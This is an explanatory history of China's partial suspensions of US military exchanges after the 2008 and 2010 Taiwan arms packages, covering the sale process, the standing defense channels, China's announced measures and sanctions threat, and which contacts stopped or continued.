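# China's suspensions of military exchanges after US arms sales to Taiwan, 2008–2010

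## Taiwan arms sales and US–China military contacts before October 2008

China suspended some of its military contacts with the United States in October 2008 and again in January 2010, each time just after the US president formally notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory. The sales were worth about $6.5 billion in 2008 and $6.4 billion in 2010. Military contacts are the visits, talks, exercises, port calls and phone links between the two countries' armed forces. A suspension is a halt to some or all of them, whether or not Beijing announces it. The episodes have some relevance today because a government that halts military talks over Taiwan might also halt talks on other sensitive subjects, such as the security risks of artificial intelligence.

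### Why the United States sells arms to Taiwan

Until 1979 the United States recognized the Republic of China, the government in Taipei, and had a defense treaty with it. That year Washington recognized the People's Republic of China in Beijing instead and gave up the treaty. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supply the arms Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, a history of the sales since 1990, points out that section 3(b) of the Act requires the president and Congress to decide what to sell "based solely" on their judgment of Taiwan's needs. Under that wording, Beijing's objections are not grounds for withholding arms.

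In a joint communiqué with Beijing on August 17, 1982, President Ronald Reagan agreed to reduce US arms sales to Taiwan. He made clear that sales would continue under the Taiwan Relations Act and that he expected the Taiwan question to be resolved peacefully. In a memo, he made the quantity and quality of the arms depend entirely on the threat from China.

Reagan also gave Taipei the Six Assurances, including that Washington had not agreed to set an end date for the arms sales or to consult Beijing about them, and that it would not mediate between Beijing and Taipei.

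China can cite the communiqué as a promise that sales would shrink. American officials can answer that the promise depended on the level of threat to Taiwan, which has since grown, and Congress backed them in 1994 with legislation affirming that the Act's section on arms sales takes precedence over policy statements such as the communiqué. China's deeper objection, which does not depend on the communiqué, is that Taiwan is part of China, so a foreign power that sells it weapons is arming one part of the country against the rest.

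In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which critics called a breach of the communiqué. China quit talks on arms control in the Middle East in protest. In November it also transferred M-11 ballistic missiles to Pakistan, although the Congressional Research Service leaves open whether it would have done so without the sale. China could hardly have suspended military contacts, because the United States had already suspended them after the Chinese army killed demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989, and did not resume them until 1993.

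### From request to delivery

A government-to-government sale begins when Taiwan submits a Letter of Request. Officials in the Defense Department, the State Department and the White House's National Security Council then decide whether to proceed. They can also stop a sale at the outset by refusing to accept the letter, as the George W. Bush administration did when Taiwan tried three times in 2006 and 2007 to submit one for new F-16 fighters.

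To proceed with a sale, the administration must notify Congress, which in practice it does twice. In 2007, it first sent a classified, informal notice 20 calendar days before any formal step, giving lawmakers a chance to object in private (Congressional Research Service, 2007). China reacts to the formal notification, which is public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), the president must formally notify Congress of any sale to a buyer such as Taiwan if it involves major defense equipment worth $14 million or more, other defense articles or services worth $50 million or more, or design and construction services worth $200 million or more. A period of 30 calendar days then begins, and congressional recesses do not pause it.

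During those 30 days Congress can pass a joint resolution forbidding the sale. It has never blocked a sale that way, though members' objections have changed the timing and contents of some. Congress can still pass a law blocking a sale at any point up to delivery. After the 30 days, the administration may send Taiwan a Letter of Offer and Acceptance. Taiwan signs it if it still wants the weapons and its legislature has funded the purchase. Manufacturing or refurbishment then begins.

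The sale of P-3C submarine-hunting patrol aircraft shows how long this process can take. George W. Bush approved a sale of 12 in April 2001. Taiwan objected to the price of new aircraft and settled for refurbished ones. Its government then could not get a budget through the legislature, where the largest opposition party, the Kuomintang, was fighting Taiwan's president over defense spending. The legislature approved the first funds in June 2007. Bush notified Congress that September, Lockheed Martin received the refurbishment contract in March 2009, and the work was to run until 2015.

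A notification is also a poor guide to what Taiwan finally buys. In March 2004 the Pentagon notified Congress of two early warning radars for up to $1.8 billion, but Taiwan bought only one, under a $752 million contract. It bought 120 of the 200 air-to-air missiles listed in a 2000 notification. So when China protests on the day of a notification, it is protesting a proposed sale. The weapons may be years from delivery, and some will never arrive. The president also chooses when to notify Congress. Until 2001 American and Taiwanese officials settled requests at annual talks, the only fixed date in the arms sales calendar, but Bush dropped the talks and considered each request as it came.

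### The military contacts that existed by 2008

Shirley Kan, the Congressional Research Service's specialist in Asian security, compiled for Congress a dated record of meetings between the two armed forces since 1993 (*U.S.-China Military Contacts*, 2014). Her record shows that the relationship broke down repeatedly, over China's missile exercises near Taiwan in 1995–1996, NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the collision of a Chinese fighter with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane in April 2001. After the collision, the United States reduced contacts. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ruled out ship visits and approved other contacts case by case. In September 2005, Admiral William Fallon, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, still called the interaction "exceedingly limited".

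By the autumn of 2008 the two sides had four standing channels, meaning regular arrangements for officials to talk.

| Channel | Start | Who led for each side | Recorded use in 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Consultative Talks (DCT) | December 1997 | US under secretary of defense; a deputy chief of China's general staff | Ninth round, Washington, December 2007 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) | December 2006 | US deputy assistant secretary of defense; director of the Chinese military's Foreign Affairs Office | Second round, Shanghai, February 2008 |
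| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | Signed January 1998 | Head of strategic planning at US Pacific Command; a deputy chief of staff of China's navy | Annual meeting, Qingdao, February 2008 |
| Defense Telephone Link | Agreed February 2008 | Senior defense officials and commanders | Call about earthquake relief, May 2008 |

The DCT were the senior policy talks, usually held once a year. The December 2007 round covered Taiwan, North Korea, Iran's nuclear program and the next year's exchanges. The DPCT grew out of a dispute over American surveillance in China's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. China objects to the surveillance, while the United States considers it an ordinary exercise of freedom of navigation. The dispute had stalled the maritime safety meetings, so in 2005 officials moved it to a separate policy dialogue, which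 became the DPCT in 2006.

The MMCA required the two sides to hold meetings about safety at sea and in the air, but little else. Kan calls it an arrangement "to talk about talking". It contained no rules for encounters between ships and no procedure for communicating in a crisis. The two sides held their first joint search-and-rescue exercise under the agreement in the autumn of 2006, after eight years of discussion.

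The Defense Telephone Link was meant to fill part of that gap. After the 2001 collision, the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, had found that neither the Foreign Ministry nor the military would answer or return his calls. The Pentagon proposed a hotline in February 2004. China gave no encouraging sign until June 2007, agreed in principle that November and signed in February 2008. Admiral Timothy Keating, Fallon's successor, made the first operational call in May, to discuss two American transport planes carrying supplies to survivors of the Sichuan earthquake. Because the call concerned relief supplies, it was an easy test of whether China would answer.

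Besides these channels, the two militaries had less formal contacts through visits, port calls and exercises. Rumsfeld went to Beijing in October 2005, and General Guo Boxiong, China's highest-ranking officer, returned the visit in July 2006. American warships called at Qingdao, Shanghai and Hong Kong. A Chinese destroyer sailed to Pearl Harbor and San Diego in September 2006, and Chinese officers watched an American exercise with three aircraft carriers near Guam. Younger officers from each country also visited the other. These contacts did not have the standing of an annual meeting, so either government could cancel a visit without breaking an agreement.

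### Who speaks for China

The Communist Party's Central Military Commission commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In 2008 the commission's chairman was Hu Jintao, who was also the party's general secretary and the country's president.

China's defense minister, unlike the American secretary of defense, commands no forces. His ministry exists largely to deal with foreigners, and its titles give Chinese officers a rank that foreign governments recognize. The ministry and the PLA overlap so closely that Kan describes the same Foreign Affairs Office as the PLA's in one entry and the Defense Ministry's in another. The minister usually has a seat on the Central Military Commission. General Cao Gangchuan, minister until early 2008, was one of its vice chairmen, and his successor, General Liang Guanglie, was an ordinary member. Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld as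 secretary of defense, later called a vice chairman of the commission, General Xu Caihou, his "counterpart" while Liang was minister.

The serving officers whom the Americans met most often, such as Deputy Chief of General Staff Ma Xiaotian at the DCT, therefore could not decide whether contacts would continue. The civilian Foreign Ministry also had a role. Foreign warships needed its approval to enter Hong Kong, and in November 2007 the ministry refused.

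### The refusals of 2007

The Bush administration notified Congress of proposed arms sales to Taiwan on four dates in 2007. The first two notifications, in February and August, covered missiles worth $421 million and $125 million, and Kan records no Chinese refusal in response to either. Three weeks after the February notification, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Peter Pace, visited China, where his hosts let him sit in an Su-27 fighter. The head of the US Navy boarded a Chinese submarine days after the August notification.

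On September 12 the administration notified Congress of the P-3C aircraft and a batch of naval air-defense missiles, together worth about $2.2 billion. On November 9 it added a $939 million upgrade to Taiwan's Patriot missile defenses. This time China refused to hold military exchanges, including the annual MMCA meeting due in October. Later in November it turned American ships away from Hong Kong. Two minesweepers, the USS *Patriot* and USS *Guardian*, had asked to refuel there as a storm approached. The aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* and its escorts had planned to spend Thanksgiving there, and sailors' families were waiting to meet them. President Bush raised the refusals with China's visiting foreign minister on November 28, and the Pentagon lodged a formal protest.

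The size of the sales may explain the difference, but the politics had changed as well. In June Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, had proposed a referendum on joining the United Nations under the name "Taiwan", which Beijing saw as a step toward formal independence. Washington also opposed the referendum but continued to sell arms. Kan attributes the refusals to the September and November notifications. The referendum probably made any large sale that autumn look worse to Beijing, and four notifications in one year are too few to separate its effect from that of the size of the sales.

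China also continued some military contacts. Gates visited Beijing on November 4–6, after the missed MMCA meeting and before the dispute over port calls in Hong Kong, and secured an agreement in principle on a hotline, which the Pentagon had wanted for nearly four years. On December 3, 24 days after the Patriot notification, Ma Xiaotian was in Washington for the ninth DCT, where the agenda included the canceled visits and port calls. Keating toured China in January 2008, and General Guo demanded an end to the arms sales when they met. In the last week of February, the two sides held the first annual MMCA meeting since 2006 and the second DPCT, and signed the hotline agreement.

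Washington does not seem to have canceled a sale to bring about this recovery, and the P-3C program went on to a contract. Bush then sent Congress no further notifications of major arms sales to Taiwan for almost eleven months, until October 3, 2008, but the DCT had resumed well before anyone in Beijing could have noticed a pause. The contacts of early 2008 were, if anything, more ambitious than those before the refusals. In April experts from both countries held their first talks on nuclear strategy, and in July Keating and a visiting Chinese general agreed to plan two humanitarian relief exercises, which would have been the two militaries' first joint exercises on land.

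## The 2008 and 2010 arms packages and China's announced responses

The recovery of early 2008 lasted until October 3, when George W. Bush's administration notified Congress of six proposed arms sales to Taiwan. Congress received no further notification of a major government-to-government sale to Taiwan until January 29, 2010, when Barack Obama's administration sent five. In 2008 China suspended military contacts without announcing it, and American officials were the first to disclose the suspension. In 2010 China announced a suspension within a day, along with other measures, including its first public threat to punish the American companies involved.

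### The contents of the two packages

The Congressional Research Service lists these contents and values:

| | October 3, 2008 | January 29, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defense | 330 Patriot PAC-3 missiles, $3,100 million | 114 Patriot PAC-3 missiles, $2,810 million |
| Helicopters | 30 Apache attack helicopters with missiles, $2,532 million | 60 Black Hawk utility helicopters, $3,100 million |
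| Radar aircraft and command networks | Upgrade of 4 E-2T early warning aircraft, $250 million | Technical support for the Po Sheng command network, $340 million |
| Anti-ship missiles | 32 submarine-launched Harpoons, $200 million | 12 Harpoon training missiles, $37 million |
| Anti-tank missiles | 182 Javelins, $47 million | None |
| Ships | None | 2 refurbished Osprey minehunters, $105 million |
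| Aircraft spare parts | $334 million | None |
| Total | $6,463 million | $6,392 million |

These values are estimates, and some are upper limits. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *PATRIOT Advanced Capability-3 Guided Missiles* (2008), the Pentagon's notice for the largest item in the first package, gives a cost of up to $3.1 billion "if all options are exercised". A fact sheet from the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy in Taipei, gives different figures, with fewer Javelins and slightly more expensive minehunters. The differences total $30 million.

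The 2008 and 2010 packages were within $71 million of each other in value, and Patriots and helicopters made up about nine-tenths of each. Neither included the new F-16 fighters or the submarine design that Taiwan also wanted. The weapons were similar enough that they probably do not explain why China responded more vocally in 2010.

The PAC-3 is an interceptor that shoots down ballistic missiles, which China relied on heavily to threaten Taiwan. According to the Pentagon, China had deployed 1,050 to 1,150 short-range ballistic missiles opposite the island by late 2008. The two packages together offered Taiwan 444 PAC-3 interceptors.

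China had let many earlier sales pass with little or no public response. *China-US Relations* (Lye and Bo, 2010), a National University of Singapore paper, lists China's public response to each major notification from June 2002 to October 2008. It records none to the $875 million sale of Kidd-class destroyers in November 2002 or to a $775 million sale of communications equipment in 2003. After the $1.8 billion radar notification of March 2004, the Foreign Ministry asked for "clarification" and urged Washington to keep its commitments. The October 2008 package was more than three times as large as the radar sale and the largest since President George H. W. Bush's sale of F-16s in 1992, so its size is a plausible reason for the suspension. But China also had less to suspend in 2002 and 2003, when Rumsfeld was still restricting contacts after the EP-3 collision.

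### October 2008: a large sale during a thaw

Bush had less than four months left in office, and relations between Beijing and Taipei were better than they had been in years. Ma Ying-jeou of the Kuomintang had succeeded Chen Shui-bian as Taiwan's president on May 20. His government and Beijing held the first talks between the two sides in a decade on June 12–13, and they expanded charter flights and tourism in July. Ma's national security adviser worried about an arms announcement during the June talks, but on July 12 Ma said publicly that Taiwan still considered the weapons important and urgent. After the notifications, he thanked Washington a few hours before China denounced the sale (Dawn, *China denounces proposed US arms sales to Taiwan*, 2008).

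China's refusals in 2007 could have been responses to US arms sales, Chen's referendum, or both. By October 2008 Chen had left office and his successor was negotiating with Beijing, yet China suspended military contacts over the new arms package. A large sale was evidently enough to prompt a suspension, even without a provocative government in Taipei.

China responded over four days. On Saturday, October 4, Foreign Ministry spokesman Liu Jianchao said the decision had seriously damaged China's interests and its relations with the United States. China Daily (2008) reported that Vice Foreign Minister He Yafei had summoned the American chargé d'affaires to protest.

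On October 6, 2008, American officials told the Associated Press that Beijing had informed them it would not go ahead with several senior visits and other military plans. "China's continued politicization of our military relationship results in missed opportunities," said Major Stewart Upton, a Pentagon spokesman (China Digital Times' *China Cancels Military Contacts With US In Protest*). Upton also said that China had canceled or postponed senior exchanges on disaster relief due before the end of November. The response already went beyond military contacts, as China also called off talks with the State Department on the spread of weapons.

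China confirmed the suspension on Tuesday, October 7. Qin Gang, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that the sale had "created obstacles" to military exchanges but could not say which plans China had canceled, according to AFP's *US arms sales threaten peace in Taiwan Strait* (2008). A Defense Ministry spokesman said the same day that the deal had ruined years of Chinese efforts to build trust with the Pentagon, and that Washington bore full responsibility (Li and Li, *US decision to sell arms hurts trust*, 2008). Both ministries presented the interruption as a result of the sale rather than a Chinese decision.

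Upton had defended the sale by citing the Taiwan Relations Act. Qin replied that the United States had no right to put "its domestic law above international laws" and accused it of breaking its agreement with China to reduce arms sales, a reference to the 1982 communiqué.

Beijing tried to keep the dispute from damaging its relations with Taipei. WikiLeaks' *Cable 08BEIJING4080* (2008), a leaked report from the US embassy in Beijing, describes an October 10 conversation between an American diplomat and a scholar at a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security. The scholar said Beijing had decided to portray the United States as "the bad guy" and protect its ties with Taiwan. He said Chen Yunlin, the head of the Chinese body that negotiates with Taiwan, would "definitely" make his planned visit to the island. A second scholar, from a think tank affiliated with the PLA, told the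 embassy on October 20 that the arms sale had worried him until the government confirmed the visit. These are the impressions of two well-placed scholars, not a record of any decision, but they fit what China did. It suspended military exchanges with the United States and continued talks with Taiwan.

### January 2010: Obama's first package

Obama's first year had gone fairly well from Beijing's point of view. He visited China in November 2009 and issued a joint statement with Hu Jintao. But American officials were open about the fact that more arms sales were coming. Raymond Burghardt, chairman of the American Institute in Taiwan, went to Taipei days after Obama's trip and assured Ma that Washington would meet Taiwan's defense needs. In December he said of the sales that "no one should be surprised when we move forward."

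Chinese warnings began before the notification. In early January 2010, the Pentagon announced a contract with Lockheed Martin to supply Patriot missiles to Taiwan. China's Defense Ministry spokesman, Huang Xueping, accused Washington of clinging to the Bush administration's plan and reserved the right to take "further actions". UPI (2010) reported on January 9, citing China's state news agency, Xinhua, that this was the fourth time in a week that a Chinese spokesperson had condemned the sales.

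By then the two governments were also quarreling over other issues. On January 12 Google disclosed a cyberattack on its systems and threatened to leave China, and the State Department and the White House raised the matter with Beijing. On January 17 China sent a junior diplomat to a meeting of foreign ministers in New York on Iran's nuclear program, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton later publicly pressed China to support tougher action. Obama also planned to meet the Dalai Lama, Tibet's exiled spiritual leader, whom Beijing regards as a separatist.

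These disputes make it harder to say how much of China's anger came from the arms sales alone. In his protest on January 30, He Yafei also complained about American trade protectionism. But Lye and Bo observe that China "barely flinched" over Google and Iran, then reacted swiftly and furiously to the arms package. China also cited the arms sales as the reason for the measures it announced. The other disputes may have sharpened its tone, but China had suspended military contacts over a package of similar size in 2008 without them.

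American officials tried to prevent a suspension. They told China about the package on January 29, before they notified Congress. Asked whether Beijing might cut military exchanges again, one official said there were "lots of good reasons why they shouldn't", and that the administration had been telling the Chinese so (Kaufman 2010, *Pending Arms Sale Designed to Meet Taiwan's Self-Defense Needs*).

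The officials also argued that American arms gave Taiwan's leaders the confidence to negotiate with China. He Yafei argued instead that selling arms while relations across the strait were improving would encourage supporters of Taiwan's independence. The improvement in those relations did not bring Washington and Beijing closer on arms sales.

### The four measures of January 30

On Saturday, January 30, He Yafei summoned the American ambassador, Jon Huntsman. Major General Qian Lihua, director of the Defense Ministry's Foreign Affairs Office, summoned the embassy's defense attaché. Xinhua published the two ministries' statements in English the same day. As CCTV's *China to halt military exchanges, punish U.S. companies for arms sales* (2010) relates, the Foreign Ministry set out four responses:

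- China would "partially halt" exchange programs between the two armed forces.
- It would postpone talks between vice ministers on strategic security, arms control and the spread of weapons, which were due soon.
- It would impose sanctions on the American companies involved in the sales.
- Cooperation between the two countries on major regional and international issues would inevitably suffer.

The last of these responses, reduced cooperation with the United States, was more a prediction than a decision. The ministry named no issue on which China would cooperate less, although Washington was then seeking China's help over Iran and North Korea.

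The Defense Ministry described the military measure slightly differently. Huang announced that China would suspend "scheduled visits" between the armed forces, and said of the dispute over Taiwan, "We will never give in or compromise in this issue" (CCTV's *China suspends military visits with U.S. over planned arms sales to Taiwan* (2010)). Qian demanded that Washington withdraw the sales and end its military links with Taiwan, and he too reserved the right to take further action. Neither ministry gave an end date or published a full list of the suspended visits. The wording left China free to decide case by case which contacts to continue.

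In *China*, a commentary published the next day, Douglas Paal (2010) took the word "partial" as a sign of restraint. Paal, Washington's former unofficial representative in Taipei, wrote that China had suspended all military exchanges in 2008 and had found restarting them harder than expected. This probably overstates the difference between 2008 and 2010. In October 2008 the Pentagon said that China had canceled or postponed "several" exchanges, and Xinhua later wrote that China had "curtailed" exchanges that year. Both suspensions may have been partial, and China may just have been more explicit about that in 2010.

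In 2008 Chinese officials told the Americans privately, the Americans told the press, and Beijing confirmed the news a day later. In 2010 the order was reversed, and the Chinese public heard first. Pentagon press secretary Geoff Morrell said on Sunday, January 31, that the Pentagon had still received no formal notice of the suspension or the sanctions, according to The Washington Times (2010). Morrell regretted both. Defense Secretary Robert Gates hoped the suspension would be temporary and still planned to visit China that year.

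The Chinese government seems to have been calmer in private than in public. On January 30 it publicly demanded that Washington revoke the whole package. The same day, Jeff Bader, Obama's senior adviser on Asia at the National Security Council, met China's ambassador in Washington and pointed out which weapons the president had not authorized. The Congressional Research Service reports that the ambassador had already noticed the omissions and said they would soften China's reaction.

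Observers immediately disagreed about how much had changed. Cara Anna's Associated Press article *China suspends military exchanges with U.S. over arms sales to Taiwan* quoted an analyst at the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, who called China's response the "strongest reaction we've seen so far in recent years". Paal thought that American newspapers were exaggerating and that China was still protesting through "well-worn channels".

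Paal was right about much of it. China had suspended military contacts and postponed talks on the spread of weapons in 2008. It had also linked Taiwan arms sales to other international problems before, when it quit talks on arms control in the Middle East over the F-16 sale of 1992. The threat of sanctions, however, had no public precedent.

### What came of the sanctions threat

On February 2, Foreign Ministry spokesman Ma Zhaoxu repeated the threat, saying that companies which sold weapons to Taiwan over China's objections "will face sanctions". He urged American firms to stop promoting or taking part in such sales (China Daily's *China urges US companies stop arms sales to Taiwan* (2010)). The ministry's announcement had named no companies, so reporters worked out the likely targets from the contents of the package. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon made the Patriot system. Sikorsky, a subsidiary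 of United Technologies, built the Black Hawk, and General Electric made its engines. Boeing made the Harpoon.

China had few ways to hurt firms that did mainly military work, because US sanctions imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen killings already barred them from selling it arms. It could do more damage to firms with large civilian businesses in China. Boeing sold airliners there and had joint ventures with Chinese partners, while United Technologies owned the elevator maker Otis. A company's exposure to Chinese retaliation therefore had little to do with its share of the arms sale. Boeing's part, $37 million worth of training missiles, was the smallest item in the package.

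China had also punished companies before without announcing it. Larry Wortzel, a former American military attaché in Beijing, told The Washington Times that China had responded to past arms sales by moving some of its airliner orders from Boeing to Airbus. Paal likewise thought only the official threat was new. He wrote that Boeing had already suffered for earlier sales because the Chinese rejected its argument that it sold the weapons only to the Pentagon, which then resold them to Taiwan.

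Companies can weigh an open threat, unlike quiet punishment, before they agree to a sale, but an open threat also makes it easier for Washington to retaliate. If a Chinese airline buys from Airbus, Washington can hardly prove that the order was political, but it could answer declared sanctions with measures of its own. Wortzel called the threat a "slippery slope for Beijing" for this reason.

The most direct pressure on record was a phone call from the Chinese embassy in Washington to an executive of at least one American defense firm. According to the Congressional Research Service, the embassy called the executive on a personal phone on a weekend in early February and gave an implied warning. The company replied that China already had a blacklist of American firms, that the call was highly inappropriate, and that the diplomat should take such messages to the State Department. It then reported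 the call to the department as harassment.

Congress's 30-day period for reviewing the package ended on February 28 without congressional action, according to Ashby and Abramson's *U.S.-Taiwan Arms Deal Angers China*, so the administration was free to offer Taiwan all five sales. In January 2015, almost five years after the threat, the Congressional Research Service still described it as vague, with a "possible, partial impact" on Boeing and General Electric. It mentions no formal sanctions on any company. Some firms may still have lost Chinese orders over the package, since China's earlier practice was to place the business elsewhere without giving a reason.

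## Which contacts stopped and which continued

China carried out the military part of its 2010 threat, but it did not end all military contact with the United States. Kan's item-by-item record shows that China refused some meetings that year and went ahead with others. Some accounts suggest a more complete break. Time, for example, wrote in 2011 that China had "severed" military contacts in January 2010. The suspension that began in October 2008 was also partial.

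### October 2008 to February 2009

| Contact | Level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Several visits due by the end of November | Senior; no names released | Canceled or postponed |
| Exchanges on disaster relief due by the end of November | Not disclosed | Canceled or postponed |
| Talks with the State Department on the spread of weapons | Civilian officials | Canceled |
| American visit to Beijing to restore exchanges, December 17–19 | US deputy assistant secretary of defense; PLA assistant chief of general staff | Held, without success |
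| Talks on missing American servicemen, January 2009 | Working level | Held |
| Coordination against pirates off Somalia, January 2009 | Naval task forces | Held |
| Chinese observers at Cobra Gold, a multinational exercise in Thailand, February 2009 | Observers | Held |

The lost exchanges are hard to count because neither government published a list. Major Upton, the Pentagon spokesman, could not immediately say which exchanges China had called off, according to Voice of America's *China Cancels, Postpones Military Contacts with US Over Taiwan Arms Sale Approval* (2008), and Kan's later record does not list them either. The cancellations Upton described ran only to the end of November, but the suspension lasted longer, since David Sedney, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, went to Beijing in mid-December to restart the exchanges and failed.

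The disaster-relief exchanges may have been the most substantial loss. Upton did not say whether they were preparations for the two relief exercises that the militaries had agreed in July to plan, but those exercises made little progress afterward. In August 2009 the US Army's chief of staff agreed in Beijing to "explore" such an exercise. Defense Secretary Gates and General Xu Caihou included disaster relief in their planned cooperation that October, and Gates secured another agreement on it in January 2011. Kan records nothing more concrete until late 2012, when about 20 American soldiers went to Chengdu for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a disaster without deploying forces. The 2008 suspension interrupted the planning within three months of the original agreement, but it cannot by itself explain a four-year delay, because contacts were active for most of 2009.

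Cooperation off Somalia continued while China was refusing senior visits. China sent warships to the Gulf of Aden in December 2008, on its navy's first long-distance operation, and in January they coordinated with the US Navy. Many other countries had ships there for the same purpose, so China could work with the Americans without treating it as part of the bilateral relationship. The PLA's defense white paper of March 2011 discussed the mission without mentioning the US Navy.

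The talks on missing servicemen had a separate basis, an agreement China and the United States signed in February 2008 that gave American researchers indirect access to Chinese military archives on the Korean War. This work continued through both suspensions.

### January to September 2010

| Contact | Level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| James Steinberg's meetings in Beijing, February | US deputy secretary of state | Postponed; held in early March |
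| USS *Nimitz* port call in Hong Kong, February | Aircraft carrier | Held |
| Conference at the US Naval War College, spring | Minor | China declined to attend |
| Visits to China by the National War College and the Capstone course, spring | Students; generals and admirals in training | China declined to host |
| Talks on missing servicemen, Beijing, April 23–30 | US deputy assistant secretary of defense | Held |
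| Sanya Initiative, an unofficial dialogue | Retired generals and admirals | Postponed; held in October |
| Meetings in Beijing, May 25 | US assistant secretary of defense and Pacific commander; PLA deputy chief of general staff | Held |
| Pentagon briefings on US defense and nuclear policy, proposed for May | Not disclosed | China declined |
| Gates's visit to China, June | US secretary of defense | China declined to host |
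| Chinese attaché's speech at a US Army command in Virginia, June | Senior colonel | Held |

Kan calls the postponement of Steinberg's trip China's "immediate response" to the arms package. Steinberg was a diplomat, so his trip was closer to the security talks between vice ministers that China had said it would postpone than to a military contact. The delay was short, about a month.

China allowed the *Nimitz* to call at Hong Kong in February 2010, within weeks of the Defense Ministry's announcement that it would suspend "scheduled visits". It had turned the *Kitty Hawk* away from the same port in November 2007, when it had announced no suspension. China's formal announcements evidently did not reliably indicate which contacts it would refuse.

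In the spring China declined several smaller exchanges, including visits by the National War College and Capstone groups. Both groups had visited China in 2009, so the refusals interrupted an established program. The visits were meant to familiarize officers with the other country's armed forces, and most of those officers were some years away from senior command. Missing one year's trip would not have affected any immediate military business.

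The meetings in May were more important. Admiral Robert Willard, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, and Assistant Secretary of Defense Wallace Gregson came to Beijing for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), an annual cabinet-level meeting that the two governments had started in July 2009. They met General Ma Xiaotian, who led the Chinese side at the DCT, and Rear Admiral Guan Youfei of the Foreign Affairs Office. By Kan's account, the Chinese officers "blasted the U.S. side for numerous faults". They also turned down a State Department proposal that Pentagon officials brief them on two recent reviews of American defense and nuclear policy. Even so, the Americans still talked to a senior Chinese officer while the suspension was in force.

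China also stopped some unofficial contacts and continued others. It postponed that year's meeting of the Sanya Initiative, in which retired American and Chinese commanders discussed military relations. Bill Owens, the retired admiral who led the American side, told the press he was "grieved". But he was in Beijing in May, and General Xu, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, met with him.

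### The refusal to host Gates

China's most prominent refusal came in June 2010. Gates was on his way to Singapore for the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual conference of defense ministers, and wanted to visit China on the same trip. He told reporters that China had turned down the request, and that its political leaders were open to a visit but its military was not. Stars and Stripes' *Mullen backs Gates on arms sales to Taiwan* (2010) reports that Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with him the next day.

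China also sent General Ma to Singapore instead of its defense minister, and he and Gates argued there in public. Ma criticized the arms sales, and Gates complained that the Taiwan issue was holding the whole relationship "hostage" (The Christian Science Monitor's *US concerned about China's military investments*). Gates also criticized the PLA for failing to act on Obama and Hu's 2009 commitment to improve military ties.

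The arms sales may not have been the only reason for the refusal. On May 20 South Korea had announced that North Korea had sunk a South Korean naval ship. China continued to support North Korea, so a visit by the American defense secretary two weeks later would have been awkward. Kan suggests that China may have found it useful to blame the arms sales. China's defense minister, General Liang Guanglie, later attributed the refusal to timing, which fits Kan's suggestion but could also have been a polite excuse.

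### Why counting canceled meetings misleads

On February 22, 2010, more than three weeks into the suspension, Mullen told a press conference that he was not aware of any ongoing military activity with China that had stopped. He could say this because the most important visits planned for 2010 did not yet have dates.

In October 2009 Gates and Xu had agreed on seven kinds of cooperation, including an exchange of senior visits in 2010. Gates and Mullen would go to China, and General Chen Bingde, the PLA's chief of general staff, would come to the United States. The Pentagon tentatively scheduled Chen's visit for the first quarter and Gates's for the second, but had no date for Mullen's. China could therefore delay the visits by declining to fix the dates, without canceling anything. All three visits slipped to 2011, and a count of canceled meetings would include none of them.

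Counting every contact on the Pentagon's 2010 program as a loss would overstate the suspension's effect. The program listed more than 60 contacts, approved only in principle, compared with about 40 that the two sides held in 2009. A dozen had no date, and many were courses and conferences that Chinese participants would have attended alongside many other groups. Some would probably not have taken place even if relations had been good.

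Lists of completed visits can also be incomplete. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, the Pentagon's 2011 report to Congress, names 25 countries that senior Chinese officers visited in 2010. It leaves out the United States, even though Ma Xiaotian visited Washington that December, so the omission is not reliable evidence of the suspension's effect. The report also lists no visit to the United States in 2008, although the suspension that year did not begin until October.

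In 2010 China suspended visits by the most senior officials and many routine exchanges. It continued to meet American officials at lower levels, and it met some fairly senior ones when they came to Beijing for other reasons. The Pentagon's 2011 report says that "working level contact" continued but that routine exchanges did not resume until the final quarter of 2010. Kan, writing in July 2010 while the suspension was still in force, described it as a halt to "some exchanges".

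Some contacts stalled for reasons other than the suspension. The talks on nuclear strategy that began in April 2008 had no second round that year. China was still putting them off in October 2009, when military contacts were active and Gates raised the subject with Xu, and Gates was asking for a strategic dialogue again in January 2011. China seems to have been reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons whether or not it was suspending some other contacts.

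### The incidents at sea in 2009

American officials worried more about accidents than about missed visits. In June 2010 Mullen called China's decision to cut military ties counterproductive and said it added to his concern about China's military programs, Voice of America reported. In a speech to the Asia Society, he argued that military contacts were opportunities "to listen and to learn from and about each other" (Asia Society, *Admiral Mullen Talks Tough on China*, 2010). That August, defense officials said that China's secrecy about its military left room for misunderstandings that could lead to miscalculation, and that resuming contacts was in both countries' interests (Garamone, *U.S. Wants Renewed Military Contacts with China*, 2010).

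The most serious encounters of the period do not fit well with the argument, which implies that dangerous encounters should be more common when the two militaries are not talking. On February 27–28, 2009, Sedney was back in Beijing for the third DPCT, and this time he called his meetings "the best set of talks" he had experienced. Four days later, Chinese vessels began to harass American surveillance ships.

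Between March 4 and 8, Chinese ships and aircraft confronted two unarmed US Navy ships, the USNS *Victorious* in the Yellow Sea and the USNS *Impeccable* in the South China Sea. The *Impeccable* was about 75 miles south of Hainan, outside China's 12-mile territorial waters but inside its exclusive economic zone. The Chinese force included a navy frigate, maritime surveillance planes, patrol and intelligence ships, and fishing trawlers. The Chinese vessels came close enough to risk a collision, and the American ships defended themselves with non-lethal force.

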